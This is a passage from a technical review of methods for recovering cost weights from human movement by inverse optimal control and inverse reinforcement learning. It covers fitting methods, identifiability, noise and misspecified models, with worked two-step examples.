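and no positive weights satisfy the left one. If the observer pins $r$ to one, the smallest residual is at $q=0$. Someone with those weights doesn't mind being away from zero and would stay at 1 for both steps, although the recorded person covered nine tenths of the distance. If the observer pins $q$ instead, the smallest residual is at $r=0$, and the predicted person jumps straight to 0. If the weights have to add up to one, the ratio is 0.69. The answer depends on the normalisation because shrinking a weight shrinks the residual, whether or not the prediction improves. A bi-level fit gives 0.81 under any normalisation that allows that ratio, since the predicted movement depends on the ratio alone.

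Researchers using the shortcut have to choose which weight to pin. In *Human Motion Segmentation using Cost Weights Recovered from Inverse Optimal Control*, Lin, Bonnet and colleagues used the method to detect when people doing squats switched from one movement to another. They slid a short window along each recording and fitted weights to every window. For each window, they pinned each weight in turn, solved the least-squares problem and kept the solution with the smallest residual. For the hesitating person, this rule would choose the version with $r$ pinned, because its residual is 0.51 and the other version's is 0.61. But the chosen version predicts the movement less accurately, missing the recording by 0.98 instead of 0.61.

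Lin and colleagues rejected any window whose residual exceeded a threshold set from simulations. A small residual can still be misleading when a window contains at least as many constraints as adjustable points on the trajectory, because the multipliers alone can then satisfy the equations and the weights mean nothing. Large residuals are also hard to interpret because, as Bečanović and colleagues note, what counts as a good value varies greatly from problem to problem. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) states that KKT-based methods often converge to the wrong weights when the recording covers an uninformative part of the movement.

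An obvious safeguard is to solve the forward problem once with the fitted weights and compare the predicted movement with the recorded one. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, report that researchers have rarely done this, although many papers use the method. They also argue against using the method in its present form on human data, because even slight noise can change the weights completely.

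### Solving both levels at once

Their own alternative keeps the aim of the bi-level fit and drops the nesting. It still minimises the distance to the recording, but it treats the predicted movement as an unknown alongside the weights and imposes the KKT conditions as constraints. For the two-step example with $r$ set to one, the problem becomes

$$\min_{x_1,\,x_2,\,\rho}\;(x_1-0.30)^2+(x_2-0.11)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\rho+2)\,x_1-x_2=1,\quad(\rho+1)\,x_2=x_1.$$

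A solver adjusts all three unknowns together. The conditions apply to the predicted movement, which can be exactly optimal even when the recording isn't. The fit therefore returns 1.71 for the first recording and 0.81 for the hesitating person, the same as the bi-level fit. The equations also have known derivatives, which the solver can use to calculate how the best movement shifts when a weight changes.

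Bečanović and colleagues tested this single-level method on a simulated 1.2-second reach by a two-joint arm, using five candidate costs and adding up to 10 degrees of random error to the joint angles. On average, a fit took 0.549 seconds, 15 times faster than a bi-level fit of the same data, which took 8.240 seconds. The predicted movements stayed fairly close to the true ones even when the added error was large.

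The method does not guarantee that the predicted movement is optimal. The KKT conditions can also hold at a movement that does not have the lowest cost, or even at the one with the highest cost nearby, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill as well as at the bottom of a valley. This did not happen in the simulations, but three of the five costs there were convex, and it could happen with more complicated bodies. The method also needs a solved forward problem as its starting point. Bečanović and colleagues tested a version without limits on joint angles and torques, an omission they consider acceptable for ordinary movements that stay well within those limits.

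The gain in speed matters most when many weights are unknown. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, fits separate weights to different phases of one reach, which multiplies the number of unknowns.

### Projecting the recording onto the optimal movements

Another way to avoid the nesting is to remove the weights from the search altogether. In the two-step example, combining the two optimality conditions to eliminate $\rho$ leaves

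$$x_1^2+x_1x_2-x_2^2-x_2=0.$$

This is a curve in the plane of possible positions, and every optimal movement lies on it. The search finds the movement on the curve nearest to the recorded positions, 0.30 and 0.11, which is 0.2995 and 0.1106. This movement then gives a weight ratio of $x_1/x_2-1$, or 1.71.

*Projected Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, 2023) uses this picture to compare the fitting methods, each of which moves the recording onto the curve differently. Bi-level fitting moves it to the nearest point, while minimising the KKT residual usually moves it to another point. If the recording is already on the curve, all the methods agree, which explains why the shortcut did so well on Johnson and colleagues' perfect data.

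Projection is harder to carry out with realistic movements. The usual formulation collects the gradients of all the costs and constraints in a matrix $J$. Weights that satisfy the conditions can exist only if the columns of this matrix are linearly dependent, which is the same as requiring

$$\det(J^{\top}J)=0.$$

Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, explain why fast solvers fail on this equation. The determinant can never be negative, so it is at its minimum everywhere on the curve, and its slope there is zero. Gradient-based solvers use a constraint's slope to find which directions they can move in without breaking it, and a zero slope doesn't give them that information.

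Dahmani and colleagues solve this by moving along the set of optimal movements instead of approaching it from outside. Under certain conditions, this set is a smooth surface, or manifold, and the weights are its coordinates. Each step solves the forward problem, as in a bi-level fit, and then solves linear equations to find how the optimal movement would change with each weight. The name "Riemannian" refers to the geometry of distances and slopes on such surfaces.

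The two-step example shows why the slopes save time. At a ratio of 1, the predicted positions are too high by 0.10 and 0.09, and raising the ratio by 0.1 lowers both by about 0.02, so a ratio about 0.48 higher should be nearly right. A search that repeats this calculation goes from 1 to 1.48, then to 1.68, then to 1.71, solving only three forward problems. The saving is larger with many weights, because a derivative-free solver has to explore every direction by trial.

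Dahmani and colleagues tested the new method on real reaches from one randomly chosen participant in the bar study, using one trajectory from each of the five starting postures. They fitted each trajectory separately, which gave five sets of weights. On average, the new method took 26.7 seconds and the bi-level fit took 100.2 seconds. The average error in the joint angles was 4.2 degrees for the new method and 4.4 degrees for the bi-level fit.

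Those error averages leave out the fifth posture, which both methods fitted worst, with errors of 8.7 degrees for the new method and 19.9 degrees for the bi-level fit. Dahmani and colleagues describe this trajectory as an exception but don't state which trajectories the averages cover. If the bi-level average of 4.4 degrees included the 19.9, the other four errors would average about half a degree, and the standard deviation would be far larger than the reported 2.2 degrees. The averages must therefore cover only the first four postures. Over all five, the errors would average about 5.1 degrees for the new method and 7.5 degrees for the bi-level fit.

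Dahmani and colleagues suggest that the fit from the fifth posture was poor because the candidate costs were limited. That may explain why the better of the two fits still missed by 8.7 degrees. It can't explain why the bi-level fit was 11 degrees worse, because both methods used the same costs and body model. The bi-level search must have stopped at inferior weights, perhaps because it reached a local minimum or because each method had only three minutes. A large error is therefore not enough to reject a list of costs until a better search has also failed. The two methods also returned different weights from the first posture, which Dahmani and colleagues attribute to local minima too. Following the slope doesn't remove that problem, so the new method still needs several starting points.

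It also requires costs that are smooth enough to differentiate twice. Absolute work, the largest contributor in the original bar study, has a kink wherever a joint switches between driving the movement and braking it. Dahmani and colleagues' list of costs includes squared power instead. An observer who wants the faster method may therefore have to give up the cost that best described the participants or replace it with a smooth approximation.

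### The maximum-entropy likelihood

All the methods so far predict one movement for each set of weights and treat any departure from it as error. The usual approach in IRL predicts a whole distribution of movements. When a given control always has the same effect, the probability density of a movement under maximum-entropy IRL is

$$p(x\mid w)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,C_i(x)\Big),\qquad Z(w)=\int \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,C_i(x)\Big)\,dx.$$

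Low-cost movements are likely, and high-cost movements are unlikely but possible. The partition function $Z(w)$ sums the exponential term over every possible movement, so that the probabilities total one. If the effect of a control is uncertain, the formula also includes the probability of each change of state, as in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The fitted weights are those that make the recorded movements most probable.

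The exponential form follows from a principle. Suppose the observer knows only the average value of each candidate cost over a person's movements. Many distributions have those averages, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the rule of choosing the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread-out one and so adds the fewest further assumptions. That distribution has the form above. As Arora and Doshi note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Challenges, Methods and Progress* (2018), finding it is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the recorded behaviour. One can see the link in the derivative of the log-likelihood for a single movement,

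$$\frac{\partial \log p(x^{\text{obs}}\mid w)}{\partial w_i}=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[C_i(x)\big]-C_i(x^{\text{obs}}).$$

If the predicted movements are jerkier on average than the recorded ones, the weight on jerk goes up. The fit is finished when predicted and recorded averages agree for every cost.

The overall size of the weights now has a meaning, which it lacks in a bi-level fit. In the two-step example, weights of $q=170$ and $r=100$ predict average positions of 0.300 and 0.111, with standard deviations of 0.039 and 0.045. Multiplying both weights by four leaves the averages unchanged and halves the standard deviations. The ratio of the weights thus describes the trade-off the person makes, and the overall size describes how consistently they make it. Estimating the size properly requires repeated movements.

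$Z(w)$ is the hard part to compute because an arm movement has too many possible variations to add up. *Diversity in Action* (2020) calls this the most daunting task in applying the method to continuous movements. One option is to estimate the sum from a sample of movements. This generally requires solving a full forward problem inside each step of the fit, which brings back the two nested searches.

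A cheaper option is to approximate the cost near the recorded movement by a quadratic function, for which the sum has a formula. The log-likelihood is then, apart from a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log\det H,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the total cost at the recorded movement and $H$ is its curvature. The slope is the same quantity that the KKT shortcut tries to make small, but here the curvature puts it in proportion. For the hesitating person, a ratio of 0 gave a small slope, which is why the shortcut chose it. But the cost was also so flat that its lowest point lay far away from the recording. The likelihood takes this into account and gives a ratio of 0.74, not far from the bi-level fit's 0.81.

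*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) uses such a local approximation and points out another advantage, that the recorded movement only has to be better than small variations of itself. Suppose someone walks round the left side of a table although the right side is slightly shorter. A bi-level fit whose inner level finds the best route overall will predict the right side and distort the weights to reduce the mismatch. The local approximation compares the walk only with other routes round the left side, so it ignores the evidence in the choice of side, which may have been the most informative thing the person did.

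## When different costs produce the same behaviour

Even if the recording contains no noise, the body model is right and the true costs are on the list, more than one set of weights may reproduce the movement exactly. The weights are identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine them. This depends on the list of costs and on which movements the observer records.

### Costs with the same minimum

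Since only the ratios of the weights matter, an observer can learn how Ana trades time against smoothness, but not how much she cares about either. Comparisons between people therefore depend on which weight is set to one. If it is the weight on acceleration, Ana's weight on time is 3.8 times Ben's. If it is the weight on time, the two have equal weights on time, and Ben's weight on acceleration is 3.8 times Ana's. Both descriptions fit the same two reaches, so only the trade-off between time and smoothness can be a trait.

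A cost can also fit perfectly because it merely restates the recording. The squared distance from any recorded movement is zero for that movement and positive for every other, so the recorded movement minimises it. In the two-step example, no weights on position and control could reproduce the movement of the person who hesitated and went to 0.60 and then 0.10, but the cost $(x_1-0.60)^2+(x_2-0.10)^2$ reproduces it exactly.

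Changing the starting point reveals this kind of cost. The other recording in that example went from 1 to 0.30 and 0.11. If the person starts from 2, the fitted weights on position and control predict 0.60 and 0.22, because doubling the start doubles the movement. The copying cost still predicts 0.30 and 0.11. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a version that is harder to detect. It rewards only the action the agent takes in each state, so it predicts the agent's behaviour from every starting point. Its predictions fail only when the environment changes and a different action becomes sensible.

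The mathematical form of a cost can be ambiguous too. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, point out that doing nothing is optimal whether the agent pays for the square of the control or for its fourth power. The same can happen when the person moves. Suppose someone starts at $s$, takes two steps and pays for the squared final position plus the squares of the two controls. The best steps are equal, and each satisfies

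$$u+s+2u=0.$$

If the person pays 4.5 times the fourth powers of the controls instead, the condition becomes

$$9u^3+s+2u=0.$$

From a start of 1, both equations give steps of −1/3, so a recording from there can't distinguish the two costs. From a start of 2, the person with squared costs finishes at 0.67 and the person with fourth-power costs at 1.03, because fourth powers penalise large steps disproportionately.

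### Exchanging a running cost for a final cost

More starting points don't always help. In the two-step example each control is added to the position, so squaring the new position gives

$$x_k^2-x_{k-1}^2=2x_{k-1}u_k+u_k^2.$$

When we add this up over the two steps, the intermediate position cancels:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(2x_{k-1}u_k+u_k^2\big)=x_2^2-x_0^2.$$

The left side is a running cost, which accumulates at every step, and the right side is a final cost minus a constant, because the starting state is fixed.

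Suppose Cara minimises the sum of her squared control and her squared final position. Dan's cost also includes squared control, but it has no term for his final position. Instead, it adds $2xu+u^2$ at each step, which is negative whenever the step brings him closer to zero, so it rewards progress. From a given start, their total costs differ by the same amount for every possible movement, so they move identically. Starting from 1, for example, both go to 0.67 and then 0.33. Even unlimited perfect recordings of this task could not distinguish them.

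Reward learning has the same ambiguity, under the name potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and each time the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to its reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. Over an endless sequence of steps the terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi$ at the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such additions never change which behaviour is optimal. Apart from rescaling the reward or shifting it by a constant, no other change is safe in every environment. Dan's progress term has this form, with squared position as the potential and no discounting. His movement stops after two steps, so the potential at the end doesn't cancel,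 and what remains is Cara's final cost.

Net mechanical work, which Berret and colleagues avoided by using absolute work, is a realistic example of a cost whose weight can't always be recovered from behaviour. Between two fixed postures, its weight could take any value without changing the predicted movement. In the bar task, a weight on net work would be indistinguishable from a preference for finishing low on the bar.

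Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, show how general the exchange is for linear systems with quadratic costs and a fixed duration. Let the state follow $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, and let the matrices $Q$ and $H$ hold the running and final weights on the state. For any symmetric matrix $S$ with $SB=0$ and any number $\tau$, replacing the weights with

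$$Q+\tau(A^{\top}S+SA)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H-\tau S$$

leaves the best control unchanged. The condition $SB=0$ means that the control doesn't directly push the part of the state that $S$ measures. A nonzero $S$ of this kind exists whenever there are fewer independent controls than state variables, which is normal for a moving body. A force, for instance, changes velocity at once but position only through velocity. Since the rate of change of squared position $p^2$ is $2pv$, an observer can add a running cost on position times velocity and subtract the same amount from the weight on final squared position. If $Q$ was positive definite, a small exchange in the right direction leaves a perfectly respectable cost, so nothing would alert the observer. The two-step example has as many controls as states, which is why Dan's cost had to include the control.

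Removing the end of the movement doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, study agents who keep their average cost low over an unlimited time. They show that the state weights are in general not identifiable, even with the control weight fixed. In their example, the next position is $p+v$, and the agent pays for $p^2$ and squared control. For small positive $\alpha$, the state cost

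$$p^2+2\alpha pv+\alpha v^2$$

leads to the same behaviour. The extra part equals $\alpha\big((p+v)^2-p^2\big)$, the change in squared position over one step, so it averages out in the long run. An observer could conclude that the agent dislikes speed when it cares only about position and effort.

### A rank test for the weights

An observer can check for such ambiguities before trusting a fit. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) put the optimality conditions into a "recovery matrix" and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations it contains. The test also works on part of a movement.

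Suppose someone starts 13 cm from a target and takes three steps, to 5, 2 and 1 cm. These positions are optimal if squared position and squared control have equal weights, but the observer doesn't know that. Changing the first step slightly would shift every later position by the same amount, so at the optimum

$$r\,u_1+q\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)=0.$$

After seeing only the first step, of −8 cm, the observer doesn't know the later positions and has to represent their contribution by a single unknown, $\lambda$. The equation is

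$$5q-8r+\lambda=0.$$

Any ratio of $q$ to $r$ will satisfy it, given a suitable $\lambda$. After the second step, of −3 cm, there are two equations, and $\lambda$ now represents only what follows that step:

$$\begin{pmatrix}7&-8&1\\2&-3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}q\\r\\\lambda\end{pmatrix}=0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $5q=5r$, so the weights are equal. The rank of the matrix has risen from one to two, so its null space, the set of solutions, is now a single line along which only the overall scale changes. The third step adds another equation but no new information.

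With $k$ candidate costs and $n$ state variables, the matrix has $k+n$ columns. If the true costs are among the candidates, a rank of $k+n-1$ determines the weights up to scale. With $m$ controls, reaching that rank takes at least $(k+n-1)/m$ recorded steps, and more if some steps are uninformative.

An observer who left out $\lambda$, and so ignored the future after two steps, would have two contradictory equations, and the least-squares solution would put the ratio at 1.17 instead of 1. Jin, Kulić and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated movement of 100 steps with three costs. Their method settled on the right weights after about 20 steps, wherever the recording began. Methods that ignored the future needed 25 steps if the recording began at the first step and 60 if it began at the third.

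The rank can also be too high. For the hesitating person, the two optimality conditions are independent and there are only two weights, so the only solution is to set both to zero, and the list can't explain the movement. The rank stays too low if the list includes both Cara's final cost and Dan's progress cost. Their columns are identical, so any amount of one can replace the same amount of the other, and no recording of this task will raise the rank far enough. Jin, Kulić and colleagues prove that this happens for any list that can explain the movement in two different ways. A longer list is more likely to contain the true costs but also more likely to contain two explanations. With real data, noise usually gives the matrix full rank, so the practical test is whether the equations come much closer to having one solution than to having two.

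In another version of the test, given in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026), the weights are locally identifiable if every small change in them, apart from a change of scale, alters the predicted behaviour. The ratio in the two-step example passes, because raising it lowers both positions. A list that includes both Dan's cost and Cara's fails, because trading weight between them leaves the predictions the same. Since the test covers only small changes, a very different set of weights might still give the same predictions.

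### When more data add nothing

People often revise their plans as they move, so an observer sees only the beginning of each plan. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) analyses agents who plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first step and plan again. With linear dynamics and purely quadratic costs, such an agent follows the same linear rule at every step. If the state is position and velocity and there is one force, the rule consists of two numbers, the responses to position and to velocity. These can't determine three unknown weights, however long the recording is.

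An observer who has seen two states that aren't multiples of each other can work out the rule, so further states add no information. People's arms aren't linear, so this limit doesn't apply to them exactly. It still suggests that repeating one reach many times is a poor way to resolve an ambiguity, although repetition helps average out noise.

Weights that aren't unique can still predict behaviour well. In a simulation, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil fitted three unknown state weights to an agent of this kind, which planned ten steps ahead. The fitted weights were wrong, as the count implies they could be. With noise-free data, any weights that reproduce the recorded actions also predict this agent's action in every other state, as long as it keeps planning ten steps ahead. When the planning horizon changed, predictions from the fitted cost had an average error of 0.16 at four steps and 0.38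 at two. Copying the agent's old rule without inferring any cost gave errors of 0.70 and 1.86, respectively. Accurate predictions in the original setting therefore don't show that the cost is right, and fairly good predictions in a new setting may also come from the wrong weights.

Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, aim only for an "equivalent" cost, meaning one that produces the expert's feedback rule. That is enough for a robot that has to imitate the expert in the same setting, but not for a researcher who wants to describe the expert, because equivalent costs can imply opposite conclusions about what the expert cares about.

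### Restricting the cost

Fixing one weight removes only the ambiguity of scale. Ruling out the other alternatives requires restricting the form of the cost. Allowing only a list of eight named costs excludes the copying cost, and leaving products of position and velocity off the list excludes some of the exchanges between running and final costs.

Another common restriction ties the final cost to the running cost. Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, use the same state weights at the end of the movement as during it. They prove that the state weights are identifiable when the control weight is fixed and the starting states cover every direction. An exchange would have to move weight from the final cost to the running cost, which the restriction prevents because the two can't change independently.

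Yu and colleagues allow the final weights to be any known multiple of the running weights. Their condition for uniqueness, which resembles the rank test, is that every change in the weights other than a change of scale must violate the optimality conditions. They can also recover the dynamics from the same recordings if the agent's feedback varies enough during the movement.

These theorems give a unique answer within the restricted form, but they don't show that the form is right. If Dan's true cost has no final term and the observer allows only squared control and squared final position, the fit will be perfect and unique, but it will recover Cara's cost instead of Dan's.

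### Observing the same agent in several settings

The other remedy is to change the setting. Suppose a new handle halves the effect of each control, so that $x_k=x_{k-1}+u_k/2$. A step now changes the squared position by $xu+u^2/4$, but Dan's running cost still includes $2xu+u^2$, so these terms no longer add up to Cara's final cost. Starting from 1, Cara now moves to 0.83 and then 0.67, while Dan moves to 0.80 and then 0.60.

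This works only because Dan's cost depends on the control he applies. If it depended instead on the actual change in squared position, the terms would cancel with any handle, and he and Cara would behave identically in every setting. This is the result of Ng and colleagues again, so the observer has to decide what "the same cost" means under new dynamics before changing them.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on the state and the action. Their agents choose at random but favour better actions, and the observer knows how random the choices are. Even knowing all the choice probabilities in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities supply only 30 independent facts because the four probabilities in each state add up to one. The 10 undetermined numbers are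 the values of a potential.

A second discount factor can remove this freedom. Suppose an agent can stay in place A, stay in place B or switch between them. To its reward we add 0.1 for each step it stays in A and 1 for moving from A to B, and we subtract 0.9 for moving back. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in A for ever brings an extra $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$, the same as leaving at once, so the additions don't affect the choice. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying brings only 0.2 and leaving still brings 1, so the additions now favour leaving. An observer who sees the agent's behaviour under both discount factors can therefore tell whether its reward includes the additions.

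Cao and colleagues show that two environments or two discount factors usually identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they fail to do so when one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, because behaviour in neither environment reveals the change. Another rank test checks for this. With $N$ states there are $2N$ unknown potential values, and the equations must have rank $2N-1$ so that only constants remain undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and also treats two experts who share an environment and differ only in their discount factors.

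A deadline can also help identify the costs, since people choose differently as it approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify an unchanging reward if the observer knows the final reward and the agent can move through the states in sufficiently varied ways. A walker who always has to alternate left and right steps doesn't meet the second condition. Adding a cost to every left step and a suitable reward to every right step wouldn't change the walker's behaviour, so the observer couldn't detect it.

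All of these results assume that the cost stays the same across settings. Zhang and Ringh (2022) justify using one running cost for movements of different lengths by saying that "the principle is connected to the agent's characteristics". That may be reasonable for a programmed controller, but for people it assumes that the weights belong to the person rather than the task, which is the point in question.

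Suppose an observer records someone who finishes at 0.33 with the normal handle and at 0.60 with the new one. Dan's cost predicts both results unchanged. Cara's cost also predicts both, including the intermediate positions, if her weight on the final position rises from 1 to 4/3 when the handle changes. An observer who considers only Cara's costs will find that no single set of weights fits both settings and conclude that the weights change with the task. If the observer also considers Dan's progress cost, one set will fit both settings and the weights will appear stable.

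## How noise, similar costs and a wrong model distort the weights

Cara's and Dan's costs predicted exactly the same movements. More often, two candidate costs predict nearly the same movements. Unlimited noise-free data would then determine the weights, but real, noisy recordings may barely constrain them. Weights are practically identifiable if the available data narrow them down to a useful range. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* points out that, for differential-equation models in general, exact identifiability doesn't guarantee practical identifiability.

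Squared acceleration and squared jerk are a typical pair of similar costs. For a 30 cm reach of fixed duration, the movements that minimise each cost are at most 1.6 cm apart at any moment. Mixtures of the two costs give movements in between, so the observer has to estimate their relative weights from differences of a few millimetres.

### A valley in the fitting error

In the two-step example, a position starts at 1 and two controls move it towards 0. Suppose the observer lists two costs for being away from 0: an even cost, which counts both positions equally, and a tapered cost, which counts the final position 20% less. With the weight on control fixed at one, the total is

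$$q\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)+p\,(x_1^2+0.8\,x_2^2)+u_1^2+u_2^2 .$$

Let both true weights be 1 and the starting distance 30 cm. The best positions are then 8.24 and 2.94 cm from the target. A perfect recording determines both weights, because in units of the starting distance the optimality conditions give

$$q+p=\frac{1+x_2}{x_1}-2,\qquad q+0.8\,p=\frac{x_1}{x_2}-1 .$$

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $0.2\,p$, so solving for $p$ multiplies any error in the difference by five. If the recording puts the final position 1.5 mm too far from the target, the fit gives the even cost a weight of 0.25 and the tapered one a weight of 1.77. The fit still reproduces the recording perfectly, and the sum of the weights is almost right.

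The table compares the predictions with the perfect recording at several fixed values of the even weight. The observer refits the tapered weight for each value in the third column and keeps it at 1 in the last column.

| Even weight | Best tapered weight | Error after refitting | Error without refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 1.6 mm | 56 mm |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 0.8 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
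| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.8 mm | 13 mm |
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 mm | 23 mm |

The error forms a valley. It rises steeply when the sum of the weights changes and hardly at all when one weight replaces the other. Near the minimum, the squared error is approximately

$$E(w)\approx E(\hat w)+(w-\hat w)^{\top}J^{\top}J\,(w-\hat w),$$

where $J$ lists how far each predicted position moves when each weight changes. The eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$ measure the curvature in different directions. Here the curvature across the valley is about 1,700 times the curvature along it. If each recorded position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the fitted weights scatter by $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda}$ in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. For errors of 1.5 mm, that is 0.03 across the valley and 1.4 along it, enough to reduce either weight to zero. Bringing the 1.4 down to 0.1 would take about 200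 repetitions of the reach.

Yu and colleagues derive a similar measure for linear systems with quadratic costs. Their index is the smallest violation of the optimality conditions that a unit change in the weights can cause. The weights are ambiguous when the index is zero and unique within the restricted form of cost when it is positive, but the bound on their error grows rapidly as the index approaches zero. Dahmani and colleagues similarly suggest using the sensitivity of the predicted movement to find redundant costs and remove them from the list.

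A weight can also be poorly determined because its cost has little effect on the best movement. For the typical participant in Berret and colleagues' study, doubling the weight on the tiny geodesic term would probably change that movement very little.

### Noise in simulated reaches

Bečanović and colleagues also used the simulated reach on which they timed their single-level method to show how noise affects the weights. The five costs were joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and torque change. They added random errors to the 120 samples of each joint angle, in 11 sizes per joint from 0.1 to 10 degrees, giving 121 combinations. Each fit started from random weights.

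The trajectory error grew in proportion to the noise. With noise of 2.5 degrees at the shoulder and 0.1 degrees at the elbow, its median was 2.37 degrees. The weight error, measured as the distance between the true and fitted weights, was small at most noise levels and large at a few. In some cases the fitted weights were wrong even though the predicted movement was close. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the optimal movement, but the small change can fit the noise slightly better.

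The median trajectory error looks too large. With 240 recorded angles and four free weight ratios, most of the noise should average out and leave an error of about 0.3 degrees at most. The reported error is close to the size of the noise, so it may be the distance to the noisy recording, although the paper describes it as the distance to the true movement. The simulation also tests only one set of true weights, and others may be harder to recover.

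Bečanović and colleagues contrast this resilience with KKT-residual fits, which put the recording directly into the optimality conditions. They cite *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, 2022) as finding large errors in both weights and trajectories at noise of only 0.1 degrees. In *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne*, Colombel (2022) describes the experiment, which used ten simulated reaches by a two-joint arm, each with its own weights on eight costs, and repeated each of eight noise levels ten times. In the more realistic version, Colombel added noise to the joint angles and calculated velocities and accelerations from the noisy angles. If the angles are in radians, the five most robust reaches still had small trajectory errors at noise of about 0.06 degrees, but at 0.18 degrees the predicted movements for at least four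 of them were absurd.

Differentiation explains much of this. Suppose an angle sampled 100 times a second has random errors of 0.1 degrees. The acceleration calculated from neighbouring samples is off by roughly 2,400 degrees per second squared, while the acceleration of a smooth 90-degree rotation in 1.2 seconds peaks at about 360. When Colombel added equal noise to the angles, velocities and accelerations separately, recovery worked for seven of the ten reaches until the noise reached about 6 (in degrees, degrees per second and degrees per second squared). She therefore recommends filtering the recording or describing it with a few parameters before fitting.

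More repetitions don't remove the error that noise causes in a KKT-residual fit. In their work on testing lists of costs, Bečanović and colleagues call the method statistically inconsistent, which means that it can converge to the wrong weights even with unlimited data. The original two-step example has a single cost for being away from 0 and a true ratio of 1.70. If each recorded position has a random error of 0.05 and the weight on control is fixed at one, the KKT-residual fit converges to 1.55 with unlimited recordings. The noisy positions multiply the unknown weight in the equations, so shrinking the weight also shrinks the errors. A bi-level fit to the same recordings converges to 1.70, because in that method the position errors average out.

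The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, since they used different costs and movements. Colombel also allowed negative weights, so that a negative result could serve as a warning, and a negative weight can make the predicted movement reach enormous values. Still, noise of 0.1 degrees is far below what anyone can expect in recordings of people. Bečanović and colleagues mention errors of several degrees in hip angles during walking. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, predictions for the bar data missed the joint angles by 15.4 degrees on average with fixed weights and by 9.6 degrees with time-varying ones. Much of that error must come from the models rather than the sensors. Model errors persist from sample to sample, whereas the simulated errors were independent and partly cancelled out.

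### A wrong body and a missing cost

*A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) applies the same kind of test to walking. The researchers simulated a planar walker with five rigid links, whose gait minimised known costs, and tested how well their method recovered those costs. Researchers can also fit the movement from such a simulation with a deliberately wrong body model.

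If the model's legs were heavier than the walker's, the predicted walk would change in a smooth and consistent way that different weights could partly offset. The fit would then look better because the weights had compensated for the wrong mass. Random jitter in a recording mostly stays in the trajectory error, because no weights can reproduce it. Averaging over repeated steps reduces jitter but not the error from a wrong leg mass, which is the same on every step.

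The list of costs can be wrong too. Colombel tested this on her noise-free simulated reaches by adding costs to the list and by removing one that had generated the movement. She measured the similarity between true and fitted weights on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding six unrelated costs left the similarity at 1. Adding a scaled copy of one cost reduced it to 0.15, but a standard matrix decomposition identified the copy, and removing it made the weights correct again. Leaving out a true cost reduced the similarity to 0.78, gave some weights the wrong sign, and raised the average trajectory error to about $10^{51}$.

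Based on these results, Colombel recommends listing as many costs as possible while avoiding duplicates. This is riskier with noisy data, because each extra cost, even one that isn't an exact duplicate, can add another way for the weights to change with little effect on the fit.

A missing cost is harder to notice in a bi-level fit, which allows only positive weights and looks for the predicted movement closest to the observed one. In the two-step example, suppose the person's position and control weights have a ratio of 1, but the person also penalises the squared final position with a weight of 1. An observer who leaves out the final cost gets a ratio of 1.29. On a 30 cm reach, the prediction misses by about 1.1 cm. Most participants in the bar study had larger errors, so an observer could easily accept the fit and report a ratio that is 29% too high.

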